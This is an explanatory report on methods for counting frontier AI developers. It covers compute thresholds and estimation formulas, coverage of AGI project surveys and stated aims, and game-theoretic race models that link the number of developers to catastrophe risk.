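# Counting and tracking frontier AI developers

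## What is being counted, and why the number matters

A frontier AI developer is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest capability or largest training scale of the day. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples. Governments want to identify these organisations so they can oversee them, and researchers want to count them because the number may change how developers behave. No worldwide register exists, so people count with whatever evidence they can get, including company announcements, estimates of computing power, papers, job adverts, test scores and legal filings.

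Published totals vary widely. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps public databases on the industry, credits the most powerful systems to "a handful of companies and research labs" in *Leading AI companies*. Its estimates of chip use, launched in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), cover five labs, and its database of AI companies has 11 records. In mid-2025 it listed 33 very large models from 12 developers. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, names 20 organisations behind the "notable" models of 2025. Surveys of projects that aim at artificial general intelligence list dozens. A published summary of the Stanford report gives 1,953 newly funded AI companies in the United States in 2025 alone.

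Nearly all of this spread comes from different rules about what to count, rather than disagreement about facts. The list of 12 developers and the list of 20 organisations both draw on Epoch's data but share only eight names. Epoch's table goes back to GPT-4 in 2023 and covers only very large models, so it includes Aramco, Huawei, Inflection and Mistral. Stanford's chart covers a single year and includes models for their influence as well as their size, so the University of Illinois is on it. Most of the 1,953 companies build products and train nothing near the frontier.

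### Training compute and chips

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well on a huge body of data. The total arithmetic this takes is the model's training compute, which researchers measure in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

Running the finished model to answer users, called inference, is a separate expense from training. One answer costs very little compared with a training run, but OpenAI has around a billion users. Using reported figures, Epoch AI found that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development. This matters for counting because many companies run models that somebody else trained, and they can use large numbers of AI chips without being frontier developers.

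Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. H100e measures the rate at which chips can compute, while FLOP measures the total number of operations performed. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training, and a large run might achieve 40 percent of that. At that rate, ten thousand H100s do 4 × 10^18 operations a second and would take about two months to complete a run the size of GPT-4's. Epoch's median estimate is that OpenAI had access to 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025. Analysts can use chip figures to estimate what a developer could train, but they need training compute figures to assess what it did train.

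### The unit of count

Anyone who adds up developers has to decide what one entry is. The candidates are:

- a model, such as GPT-4;
- a training run, which may yield several models, since developers often adapt one base model into many variants;
- a research lab, meaning a team with its own leadership and research programme;
- a legal entity, the body on which the law places duties and fines;
- a corporate group, meaning a parent company and everything it controls.

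Google can appear in a count once or several times, depending on what is being counted. In Stanford HAI's chart it is one organisation with 12 notable models in 2025, because the compilers file DeepMind's research under Google. In Epoch's table of very large models it has six entries, four Gemini models and two Veo video generators. The chip data separates Google, which owns an enormous fleet of chips, from Google DeepMind, the lab inside it that uses part of that fleet. Epoch's 90 percent interval for DeepMind's compute is wide, from about 1.0 to 2.5 million H100e, mostly because outsiders can't see how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and other AI work.

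Ownership can also change without changing the research. In February 2026 the rocket company SpaceX bought xAI, the developer of the Grok models, as Tamsut (2026) reported in *Elon Musk-owned SpaceX acquires his xAI*. A count of corporate groups that had listed both companies would fall by one. A count of research labs would stay the same, as would a count of controlling owners, since Musk already controlled both companies.

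The name then changed too, from xAI to SpaceXAI in July (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). In October, Musk said it would become SpaceXSI (Chu, 2026, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*). Software that merges lists by matching names would count this one lab as three.

### Absolute and relative definitions of the frontier

An absolute definition of "frontier" sets a fixed threshold, such as 10^25 FLOP of training compute, and counts every model above it regardless of what anyone else has trained. Statutes that use compute thresholds add their own conditions. A relative definition sets the threshold relative to the current leader. Epoch AI uses both kinds. It calls a model "large-scale" if training took more than 10^23 FLOP, and "frontier" if the model ranked in the top five by training compute when it was released.

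Epoch's mid-2025 table shows how much the count depends on the way the threshold is defined. A fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP yields 12 developers. The largest model in the table is xAI's Grok-3, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26, so a rule of "within a factor of ten of the leader" sets the threshold at 4.6 × 10^25. Five developers meet it: xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Epoch gives no figure for eight of the models, but all eight come from OpenAI or Google, which already qualify, so they can't change the count. Meta qualifies on a preliminary estimate of 5.2 × 10^25 for a model still in training at the time, and if that estimate were an eighth lower, the count would be four.

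The two kinds of definition also produce increasingly different counts. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives a median forecast of 22 new models released above 10^25 FLOP in 2025, then 32, 40 and 48 in the following three years. For models within a factor of ten of the largest run to date, the median stays between 14 and 16 a year. A regulator with a fixed threshold should expect a growing workload even if the number of serious contenders stays the same.

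Their forecast also implies an upper limit on the number of developers at the very top. If the largest training run of a year uses half of all the compute that went into that year's released models, at most two developers can have trained at that scale. If it uses 5 percent, the maximum is 20. Between 2020 and 2024, the largest run's share in Epoch's data ranged from about 10 percent to 46 percent, so the maximum was between two and ten developers, assuming each trained one such model.

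The best definition depends on the source of the danger. If a model above some level of capability is dangerous in anyone's hands, the threshold should be absolute, because a developer doesn't become safe when a rival overtakes it. A relative threshold makes more sense for questions about racing. A "top five" rule is useless for counting developers because the count is always five.

### Coverage, precision and reporting lag

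Suppose that 20 organisations are frontier developers on some agreed definition. A researcher lists 15 names, 12 of them correct. The list's coverage, the share of the real population that it includes, is 12 out of 20, or 60 percent. Its precision, the share of entries that belong there, is 12 out of 15, or 80 percent. The list omits eight developers and wrongly includes three organisations, but the total of 15 doesn't show this. A worse list, with ten correct names and ten wrong ones, would match the true total of 20.

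The two qualities usually trade off. Besides its 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI found 22 that it believed to be below the line but could not confidently rule out. Adding them would catch any that really belong, at the price of many that don't. (Epoch's documentation also uses "coverage" for something else, the share of records in which a field has an entry.)

Reporting lag is the time between an activity and its appearance in a source. Suppose four of the eight missing developers finished their first large runs in March and announce them in September. The researcher's coverage of the March population then rises to 16 out of 20, but by that time others may have begun training unannounced. Kumar and Manning left 2024 out of the data they fitted because Epoch's database trails releases by a few months and probably missed some of that year's releases. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* notes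 that public information limits what it can collect, so waiting won't help with a project that never publishes, which will never enter a database of this kind.

### Different questions need different counts

A regulator looking for organisations to oversee needs the names of legal entities. It should care more about coverage than precision, because an exchange of letters can correct a wrong listing, while a company missing from the list goes unsupervised.

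Negotiators of an agreement, for example to slow development, need to know how many parties it must include to work. The right unit to count here is whoever can decide to start or stop a training run, which is often the corporate group. In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment to safety controls and audits (analysed in Gan 2026, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*). They were the chipmaker Nvidia and the developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta. The signatories include the companies behind all five labs in Epoch's chip estimates but no Chinese company, even though Alibaba alone produced 11 notable models in 2025 by Stanford HAI's count.

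A head count is a poor measure of concentration. It gives OpenAI and SpaceXAI equal weight, although OpenAI used nearly three times as much compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch's median estimates. Economists instead combine each developer's share into an index such as the Herfindahl–Hirschman index.

### Why the number itself may affect risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) makes the best-known argument that the number of developers matters. In its model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity.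 At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds losing as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/μ. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε, for an expected loss of ε/*n*. In equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing its safety level alone, the gain equals the loss. This gives a safety level of *s* = μ/(*en*), or full safety if μ is at least *en*. Otherwise, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), which grows with the number of teams.

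Armstrong and colleagues solved two further cases, one where each team knows only its own capability and one where each team knows every team's capability. The higher μ is, the more winning depends on skill rather than on cutting corners. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster at an enmity of 0.5.

| What teams know | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
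|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own only | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

When teams know each other's capabilities, more teams always mean more danger. When no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own, danger begins once the number of teams, *n*, exceeds μ/*e*, and it increases as more teams join. The exception is when each team knows only its own capabilities and the race depends mainly on skill. Five teams are then safer than two, because only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

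The model is very stylised. It assumes that all teams draw their capability from the same range, so *n* is the number of real contenders. A trailing developer that has just crossed a fixed compute threshold doesn't meaningfully add to *n*.

Newer models mostly give similar results. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts the industry's effort from safety to speed. When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though reaching the goal has negative expected value for them.

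Gan assumes that each lab keeps its own computing power as others join. With two labs, each puts 11 percent of its compute into capability research, and the risk of catastrophe is 53 percent. With three labs, those figures rise to 50 and 75 percent. With four, the research share reaches its maximum of 95 percent and the risk is 81 percent. These figures come from an assumed scenario and shouldn't be read as forecasts. Even the increase in research effort depends partly on the assumption that extra labs add no hazard of their own at a given pace. If every lab does add a fixed hazard, each one's research effort can fall as the field grows, though total risk still rises in all the cases Gan computed.

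Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a firm may also have the opposite incentive, to hold back its product so it can learn from a rival's experience. All of this is theoretical, and nobody has observed enough AI races to test it.

The number of developers may also affect how easily they can cooperate. De Neufville and Baum (2021), in *Collective action on artificial intelligence*, argue that writing on AI cooperation makes poor use of the social science of collective action. A central claim in that field, which the economist Mancur Olson made in 1965, is that small groups cooperate more easily because each member gets a larger share of the benefit of its own restraint and the others notice if it cheats. Bargaining is also simpler in a small group, since five developers form 10 pairs and 12 form 66.

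In Gan's model, if one lab slows down a little, its rivals slow down too only if the prize for winning is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the value each lab keeps regardless, where *N* is the number of labs. With two labs, any prize is enough. With three, the prize must be more than three times that value, and with five, more than 15 times.

Having few labs doesn't guarantee restraint, however. Gan's two labs still run that 53 percent risk. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms whose AI may exceed a slowly rising level of safety. Evenly matched firms pause while they are only somewhat above that level, but race once they are far above it. Large groups can cooperate if a rule binds everyone or if there is no longer a prize for being first. Gan shows that if all labs published their capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace they would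 have chosen jointly, no matter how many there were. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, which brings back part of the race.

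## Counting developers by their stated aims

The simplest way to find the organisations trying to build the most capable AI is to look for those that say they are. The usual name for that goal was long artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason across a wide range of domains. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank that studies threats to civilisation, made the fullest attempt to list the projects with this aim. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45 of them in 30 countries. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72 in 37 countries. The 37 include countries that only hosted a partner, and the projects' lead offices were in 23 countries.

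### How GCRI made its lists

Fitzgerald and colleagues started from the 2017 list and their own knowledge of the field. They went through the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, the proceedings of the AGI conferences from 2018 to 2020, and 11 earlier technical surveys. They also ran keyword searches on Google, Google Scholar and LinkedIn, and followed up the leads from all of these. They used three sources that Baum hadn't: Crunchbase, a database of companies; GitHub, where programmers share code; and suggestions from readers of the 2017 survey.

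A project counted as active if it had shown any visible activity in the previous three years, such as a paper, a blog post or a change to its website. It didn't have to show technical progress, since the work might be private. A project that publicly disbanded in 2019 therefore still counted for 2020. This rule keeps quiet projects on the list, but the total of 72 is the number of projects active at some point in 2018–2020, which may be well above the number active on any one day.

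The researchers then recorded seven attributes of each project.

| Attribute | Result for the 72 projects |
|---|---|
| Type of institution (four projects had two) | 39 private companies, 15 academic, 6 public companies, 6 nonprofits, 3 government, 7 none |
| Open-source code | 33 open, 5 on request, 34 none found |
| Military connections | 9 yes, 2 no, 61 undetermined |
| Lead country | 32 United States, 5 China, 4 United Kingdom, 29 elsewhere, 2 unknown |
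| Stated goals for the AGI (some had several) | 38 humanitarian, 26 intellectual, 11 other, 18 unspecified |
| Engagement with safety | 18 active, 12 moderate, 4 dismissive, 38 unspecified |
| Size | 30 small, 23 small-medium, 13 medium, 2 medium-large, 4 large |

The coders took statements of goals literally. They recorded profit as a goal for only the three projects that said they were pursuing it, although 45 of the 72 projects belonged to for-profit companies. Any count by stated aims has this problem, because organisations choose which of their aims to publish.

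### What the first survey missed

Nearly all of the 60 percent rise, from 45 projects in 2017 to 72 in 2020, came from a wider search. Of the 72 projects, 33 were already on Baum's list and 39 were new. Crunchbase, GitHub and readers' suggestions accounted for 26 of the new ones, so with the 2017 methods the total would have been 46.

Fitzgerald and colleagues also worked out which projects had been active in 2017. They found 70: Baum's 45, another 24 that were still active in 2020, and one that had since stopped. On this comparison, the field barely grew in three years, from 70 projects to 72. Baum's list therefore covered at most 45 of the 70 projects, or 64 percent.

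That percentage is rough. Six of the 25 missing projects had no public website until after 2017, so no search at the time could have found them. Excluding those six raises Baum's coverage to 70 percent. A later survey is also more likely to find projects that are still active. Twelve of Baum's 45 projects had become inactive by 2020, but only one of the 25 he missed had. If the projects he missed became inactive at the same rate as those he found, he missed about 33, and his coverage falls to 58 percent. Both surveys relied on published material, mostly in English, so even the corrected total is a minimum.

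Changes in the coding add some further doubt. Deciding what counts as AGI work takes judgement, and Fitzgerald and colleagues call their results "one take on AGI R&D". They revised some coding rules between the two editions and now describe one of Baum's 45 projects, MLECOG, as not being research and development. Some of the 25 additions may also come from a different view of what belongs on the list.

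Most of the missing projects were tiny, though. Both columns of counts below use the 2020 size classes, which are based mainly on the approximate number of full-time staff.

| Size in 2017 | Active projects found in hindsight | On Baum's list | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (5 or fewer staff) | 28 | 13 | 46% |
| Small-medium (5–15) | 21 | 12 | 57% |
| Medium (15–30) | 15 | 14 | 93% |
| Medium-large (30–50) | 2 | 2 | 100% |
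| Large (50 or more) | 4 | 4 | 100% |

This is a much better result than 64 percent for anyone interested in serious contenders. However, it only applies to projects that count as AGI work, so a large AI group that never mentioned AGI could be missing from both columns.

The range of sizes also makes 72 a poor estimate of how many contenders there were. The smallest projects appear to have been one person's hobby, while the largest had more than 100 full-time staff, and 53 of the 72 fell in the two smallest classes. GCRI wanted the number partly because of the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, but that model's input is the number of real contenders, so 72 is the wrong figure to use. Fitzgerald and colleagues used staff numbers as a stand-in for each project's capacity to build AGI, which also depends on funding, talent, computing power and technical approach. Projects often don't publish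 this information.

### The rule on deep learning

The most consequential choice Fitzgerald and colleagues made in the 2020 survey was to leave out groups that worked only on deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) unless they said explicitly that they were trying to build AGI. There were too many such groups to examine one by one, and including them all would have dominated the results. Researchers also disagreed about whether deep learning could lead to AGI.

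These were reasonable grounds in 2020, but every leading model today is built with deep learning. Under the rule, a deep-learning group's place on the list depended on how it described its aims. Google Brain, whose researchers helped invent the transformer design behind modern language models, was put in an appendix as "not sufficiently focused on AGI". It merged with DeepMind in 2023. A careful search of seven large technology companies, including Alibaba, Amazon and Apple, found no AGI projects.

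Aguirre's later list in *Who's Involved?* gives a way to check how well the survey pointed to today's leaders. It names nine companies that have said they intend to develop AGI or superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), Alibaba, DeepSeek and Safe Superintelligence. GCRI's 72 projects included OpenAI, DeepMind and CommAI, a project at what is now Meta. The survey rejected Alibaba and did not list Zhipu, which was founded in 2019. The other four companies did not exist in 2020, so the survey included three of the five it could have found. A list of this kind goes out of date within a few years because important developers can be very young.

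Picking those three names out of 72 would have been hard without other information. Size helped a good deal, since two of the four projects in the largest class were OpenAI and DeepMind. The other two were Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, academic efforts to simulate the brain, and neither went on to produce a frontier model. CommAI was not in either of the top two size classes, so a reader who looked only at the biggest projects would have missed Meta.

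### Who states the aim now

By late 2025 AGI had gone from a fringe idea to "a rallying cry for leading AI labs", according to Bloomberg's *Why All the Buzz About AGI?* (2025). OpenAI's mission statement includes it, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Elon Musk of xAI, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Eddie Wu of Alibaba have all described it as a goal. Meta's stated aim is now superintelligence. Mark Zuckerberg published a post on "Personal Superintelligence" in July 2025, and Meta's 2026 annual report defines the term as AI that surpasses human intelligence.

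Anthropic is hard to classify. Aguirre includes it among companies that have explicitly stated the aim, but notes that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, dislikes the term AGI, writes about "powerful AI" instead, and had not explicitly said that he wanted to build it. Aguirre lists the company because many people would regard the system Amodei describes as equivalent to AGI. This is sensible, since a count without Anthropic would be plainly incomplete. But it's a judgement about what the company is doing, and anyone who applied GCRI's deep-learning rule strictly would have to leave Anthropic out.

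Other executives have backed away from the word, as Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing About* reports. OpenAI's Sam Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, called it "outdated", and Microsoft's Satya Nadella said that AGI as his company's contract defined it would not arrive soon. Gizmodo's explanation is that language models can't reach AGI, but the companies' continued work suggests they don't believe that. OpenAI, for example, had come to see AGI as continuous progress instead of a single transformative moment, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that reviews AI companies' safety practices. A company with this view can keep pursuing AGI even if it finds the label unhelpful.

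Other tech leaders use "AGI" and "superintelligence" more freely. Nvidia's Jensen Huang wrote in September 2026 that "AGI has arrived", after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. On earnings calls that autumn, Zuckerberg and Musk began saying "superintelligence" where they used to say "AI". Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’* criticises this habit. Someone searching for superintelligence projects would now also find ordinary AI products described that way.

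Companies that say they are building AGI may mean different things by the term. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, while leaked documents defined it as a system able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. A paper by Google DeepMind's safety team sets the level at roughly the 99th percentile of skilled adults. A system might meet one of these definitions years before it met another.

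The count also depends on which documents a researcher checks. The Motley Fool's *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings* (2026) counts 29 companies that have used AGI-related language in filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission since January 2023, 21 of them for the first time after June 2025. But among the 515 companies in the S&P 500 and Nasdaq-100 indexes, only Meta used such language in its 2026 annual report. Google's parent, Alphabet, is in both indexes, and its chief executive discusses AGI in interviews. A researcher who relied on annual reports would therefore list Meta but miss Google DeepMind.

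### Meituan, a developer without the ambition

Some companies give a quite different reason for training large models. Meituan is a Chinese company best known for delivering food. In *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) give it as an example of a non-AI company that built a good language model from scratch, with 560 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In June 2026 Meituan released LongCat-2.0, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. Shen (2026) reported in *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips* that this is about the size of the Chinese lab DeepSeek's flagship model.

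Meituan trained LongCat-2.0 using more than 50,000 Chinese-made chips and 30 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, according to 王 in *美团开源万亿参数大模型 LongCat-2.0，五万卡国产算力全流程训练*. The model uses only about 48 billion of its parameters for each token. A common rule of thumb, six operations per active parameter per token, puts the training compute at about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, a little below the 10^25 threshold. In November, Meituan released LongCat-2.5, which scored between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 on several standard benchmarks and beat Opus 5 on some, according to 秦 (2026) in *美团发布LongCat-2.5大模型，“国芯国模”实现新突破*.

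Meituan's chief executive, Wang Xing, told investors in August 2026 that the company would not become a "token factory", a business that sells model output in bulk. Its models are meant to support the main business by improving service for customers and merchants and making the company more efficient. A list based on what chief executives say they want to build would leave Meituan out. Uber AI Labs was one of the 72 AGI projects that GCRI identified, but Uber has not become a frontier developer.

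Meituan isn't among the biggest spenders on AI. *美团每年砸百亿做AI，王兴不想只做外卖生意* (陈, 2026) reports that it puts over 10 billion yuan a year into AI, while ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, raised its 2026 budget for AI infrastructure to 200 billion yuan. A count of the two or three strongest contenders could reasonably leave Meituan out, but a regulator who wants to know who can train a model of this class would need to include it.

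It is also unclear how much weight a coder should give to short pieces of text. GCRI coded a project's goals from statements by the project's own team and disregarded those of the parent company. Under a rule like that, a single line about AGI on a LongCat web page might outweigh everything Wang has said. Wu and colleagues found an Alibaba advert for a robotics job that listed a passion for AGI as a bonus. It's hard to know whether such a line reflects the company's strategy or one recruiter's preference.

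### Firms that call themselves AI companies

National censuses of the AI industry use a much looser test. The UK government's AI sector study, for instance, counts any company that develops or sells AI products or services, and its totals are in the thousands. Such counts are useful for questions about jobs, investment and regional growth, but of little use for finding frontier developers, because they don't separate those developers from firms that only build on their models.

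Company filings are no more selective. The Motley Fool found that 437 of the 515 large companies it examined (85 percent) mentioned AI in their 2026 annual reports. The label "AI company" is too broad to narrow the search, whereas "AGI project" at least reduced it to dozens.

Both labels also attract exaggeration. In a separate appendix, Fitzgerald and colleagues list 39 projects that associated themselves with AGI but showed little or no sign of working on it, more than half as many as on the main list. Three were companies that said on Crunchbase they would apply AGI to medicine, investment or high-performance computing, but their listed websites didn't work. Three more, Jiva.ai, Medsis and Sigmind, mentioned AGI on Crunchbase but not on their own websites. The researchers suggest that some projects used the term to attract attention, for example from search engines.

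Many of the 39 were reading lists, student projects or small programs (one played checkers) whose owners had tagged them "AGI" on GitHub, so not all were cases of false advertising. Most of the 39 came from Crunchbase and GitHub. The main list also gained 39 genuine additions, 25 of them from the same two sites. Searching these sites improved coverage, but the researchers then had to check each project by hand to remove the false matches, which would be hard to do in a census of thousands of firms.

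Fortune (2025) reported that many researchers regard large developers' predictions of imminent AGI as marketing spin, and such predictions help justify enormous investments. This is a reason to be careful with a company's timetable, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the company is trying to build AGI. A laboratory may be too optimistic about when it will reach AGI and still be spending billions of dollars on the attempt, and the attempt is what matters for a count of developers. The small firms in GCRI's appendix, by contrast, claimed to be pursuing AGI but had hardly any visible work to support the claim.

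### Intent before capability

Stated aims remain useful because they can appear years before there is anything else to measure. OpenAI and DeepMind were on Baum's list in November 2017, seven months before OpenAI published its first GPT model. A count based on the size or performance of language models could not have singled out OpenAI then. Such a count would also miss a new laboratory that has released nothing, such as Safe Superintelligence, which announced superintelligence as its only product when it launched in 2024.

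A change in a company's stated aims can also be informative. In 2020 GCRI's researchers examined five AI labs at Alibaba and found only narrow projects. A few years later Alibaba's chief executive was talking about getting closer to AGI, and the company had become one of the most productive model developers in the world. Anyone keeping a list could record the date of such a statement and then look for matching chips, staff and training runs. It is unsafe to infer that a company has dropped the aim when an executive stops saying "AGI", because the executive may only have stopped using the term.

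Public ambitions also give outsiders a reason to ask about precautions. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute looked for safety plans at eight developers, all on Aguirre's list. It found no public plan from any of them that quantified the risk of losing control of their systems, and no public policy on existential risk from DeepSeek or Alibaba's cloud division.

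## Counting training runs above a compute threshold

A count based on training compute can include companies such as Meituan, which train large models without saying that they want to build AGI. It involves choosing a threshold, estimating the training compute of every known model, and listing the developers of models above the threshold. The main difficulty is estimating training compute, because the leading developers rarely publish it.

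### Two formulas

In Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to how it fills in its database, the preferred method is to count operations. When a model processes one token of text, it does about two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters and takes about twice as many operations again. That makes six in total, which is the rule of thumb behind the estimate for Meituan's LongCat-2.0:

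training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

DeepSeek-V3 is a convenient example because its developer published the inputs. Like LongCat-2.0, it uses only some of its parameters for any one token, about 37 billion out of 671 billion. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) gives its training data as 14.8 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore:

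6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is a third of the 10^25 threshold. Anyone who used all 671 billion parameters would get 6 × 10^25 and wrongly count DeepSeek as above it.

The other formula starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of their peak speed that the chips reach in practice. It is typically 30 to 50 percent in large runs, because chips spend time waiting for memory and for each other. OpenAI said that it trained an image model, iGPT-L, for roughly 2,500 V100-days, where one V100-day is one Nvidia V100 chip running for a day. A V100 can do 1.25 × 10^14 operations a second with 16-bit numbers, and a day has 86,400 seconds. At 30 percent utilisation:

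2,500 × 86,400 × (1.25 × 10^14) × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

OpenAI gave neither the number format nor the utilisation, so Epoch AI had to assume both. Utilisation of 50 percent would raise the compute estimate by two-thirds. The number format can matter more, and not knowing it left a fourfold uncertainty for one medical model. Epoch prefers to count operations when it can because that avoids these assumptions. When it studied the growth of training compute, it had utilisation estimates for only 22 models.

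Hardware figures are better at ruling a model out. *Thomson* (2026) reports that its larger model took about 88,000 hours of Nvidia B200 time, at a peak of 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second. At 100 percent utilisation, this comes to 7.1 × 10^23 FLOP. The developer's own estimate is 4.6 × 10^23, which implies a surprisingly high utilisation of 65 percent, but both figures are far below the 10^25 threshold.

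### Estimates from costs and test scores

For many of the most important models, outsiders know neither the parameter count and amount of training data nor the number of chips and training time, so Epoch AI estimates compute from other evidence. It estimated Mistral Large's compute from the model's training cost and what the cloud company Scaleway charges to rent chips. Comments from Anthropic suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, from which Epoch estimated a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP.

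Epoch can also estimate a model's training compute from its test scores. For each test, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute it knows, and finds the point on the curve that matches the model's score. The final estimate is the median across all available tests.

Epoch checked this method by hiding the compute of known models and estimating it from their scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and two of the seven published estimates wrongly put a model above 10^25 FLOP. A mid-sized Llama 3 model used 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP but was estimated at 2.0 × 10^25. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 but was estimated at 1.5 × 10^25, an error that alone would have added a developer to the list.

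Scores also seem to be a weaker guide to compute among the models trained with the most of it. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) relates training compute to results on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Among major developers' models, the slope was 1.10 for those below the median compute and 0.47 for those above it. On a flatter slope, the same difference in score corresponds to a larger difference in compute, so estimates based on scores are least precise for the models that matter most in a frontier count.

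Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes Epoch's data, explains the labels for this uncertainty. "Confident" means the true value should be within a factor of 3 of the estimate, "likely" within a factor of 10, and "speculative" within a factor of about 31, each with 90 percent probability. For a "likely" estimate of 3 × 10^25, the range is therefore 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^26, which includes both of the thresholds regulators commonly use.

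Epoch's mid-2025 list of 33 models above 10^25 FLOP marks nine compute estimates as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. The nine high-precision estimates are for models from seven developers: ByteDance, Huawei, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, xAI and Zhipu. None is for a model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. A researcher who counted only models with high-precision estimates would therefore leave out three of the most important frontier developers.

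Epoch included some entries by judgement. Inflection said it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40 percent of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP on Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch entered the model at exactly 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP because it outperformed Inflection-2, which had used that much.

### What Epoch's dataset counts

Most counts of large models use Epoch AI's dataset of notable models. A model qualifies if it advanced the state of the art, received more than 1,000 citations, had over a million monthly users, cost over $1 million to train, or was historically significant. Epoch AI automatically searches the web for new models every week and aims to add major ones within two weeks of release. In June 2026, its online documentation defined "frontier" models as those in the top ten by compute when released, rather than the top five, so comparing counts of frontier models requires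 checking which rule each count used.

Listing the models above a threshold takes a more deliberate search. For the 10^25 FLOP list, Epoch AI reviewed every recent release from seven companies that it knew had enough chips. It then checked leaderboards, including two focused on China, for models that scored at least as well as the weakest model known to be above the threshold. Video generators have no standard tests, so Epoch compared them with Meta's Movie Gen, which used slightly less than 10^25 FLOP. Epoch included OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 because people preferred their output to Movie Gen's and both companies had plenty of chips.

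In its forecasting work, Epoch counts training runs, so it counts a base model and any models adapted from it by further training as one. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built from it, count once. This avoids counting many variants separately, though some of them are important in their own right. Epoch applies the rule less strictly in the list of 33 models, which has separate entries for GPT-4o and the reasoning models o1 and o3, though Epoch thinks OpenAI probably built o1 and o3 on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. Merging these entries could lower the number of models but not the number of developers.

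Coverage falls quickly below the frontier. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10^23 FLOP. Only 156 of them were notable, and only 84 of those had a specific compute estimate. A count based on those 84 would miss about three-quarters of the known models, as well as the secret ones. When Epoch first counted models at this scale, it confirmed 81 and found another 86 that might have qualified.

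Lowering the threshold also brings in many more countries. The 12 developers with models above 10^25 are based in the United States, China, France and Saudi Arabia. By August 2026, Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country* (2025) covered 20 countries and territories with models above 10^23. It assigns models to countries by the location of their researchers' institutions, so one model can count for several countries.

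Stanford HAI's AI Index counts the notable models without a compute threshold. In its count for 2025, the United States has 50 models, China has 30 and South Korea has five. Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom have one each. Among organisations, OpenAI leads with 19, ahead of Google (12) and Alibaba (11). Anthropic has seven and xAI has five.

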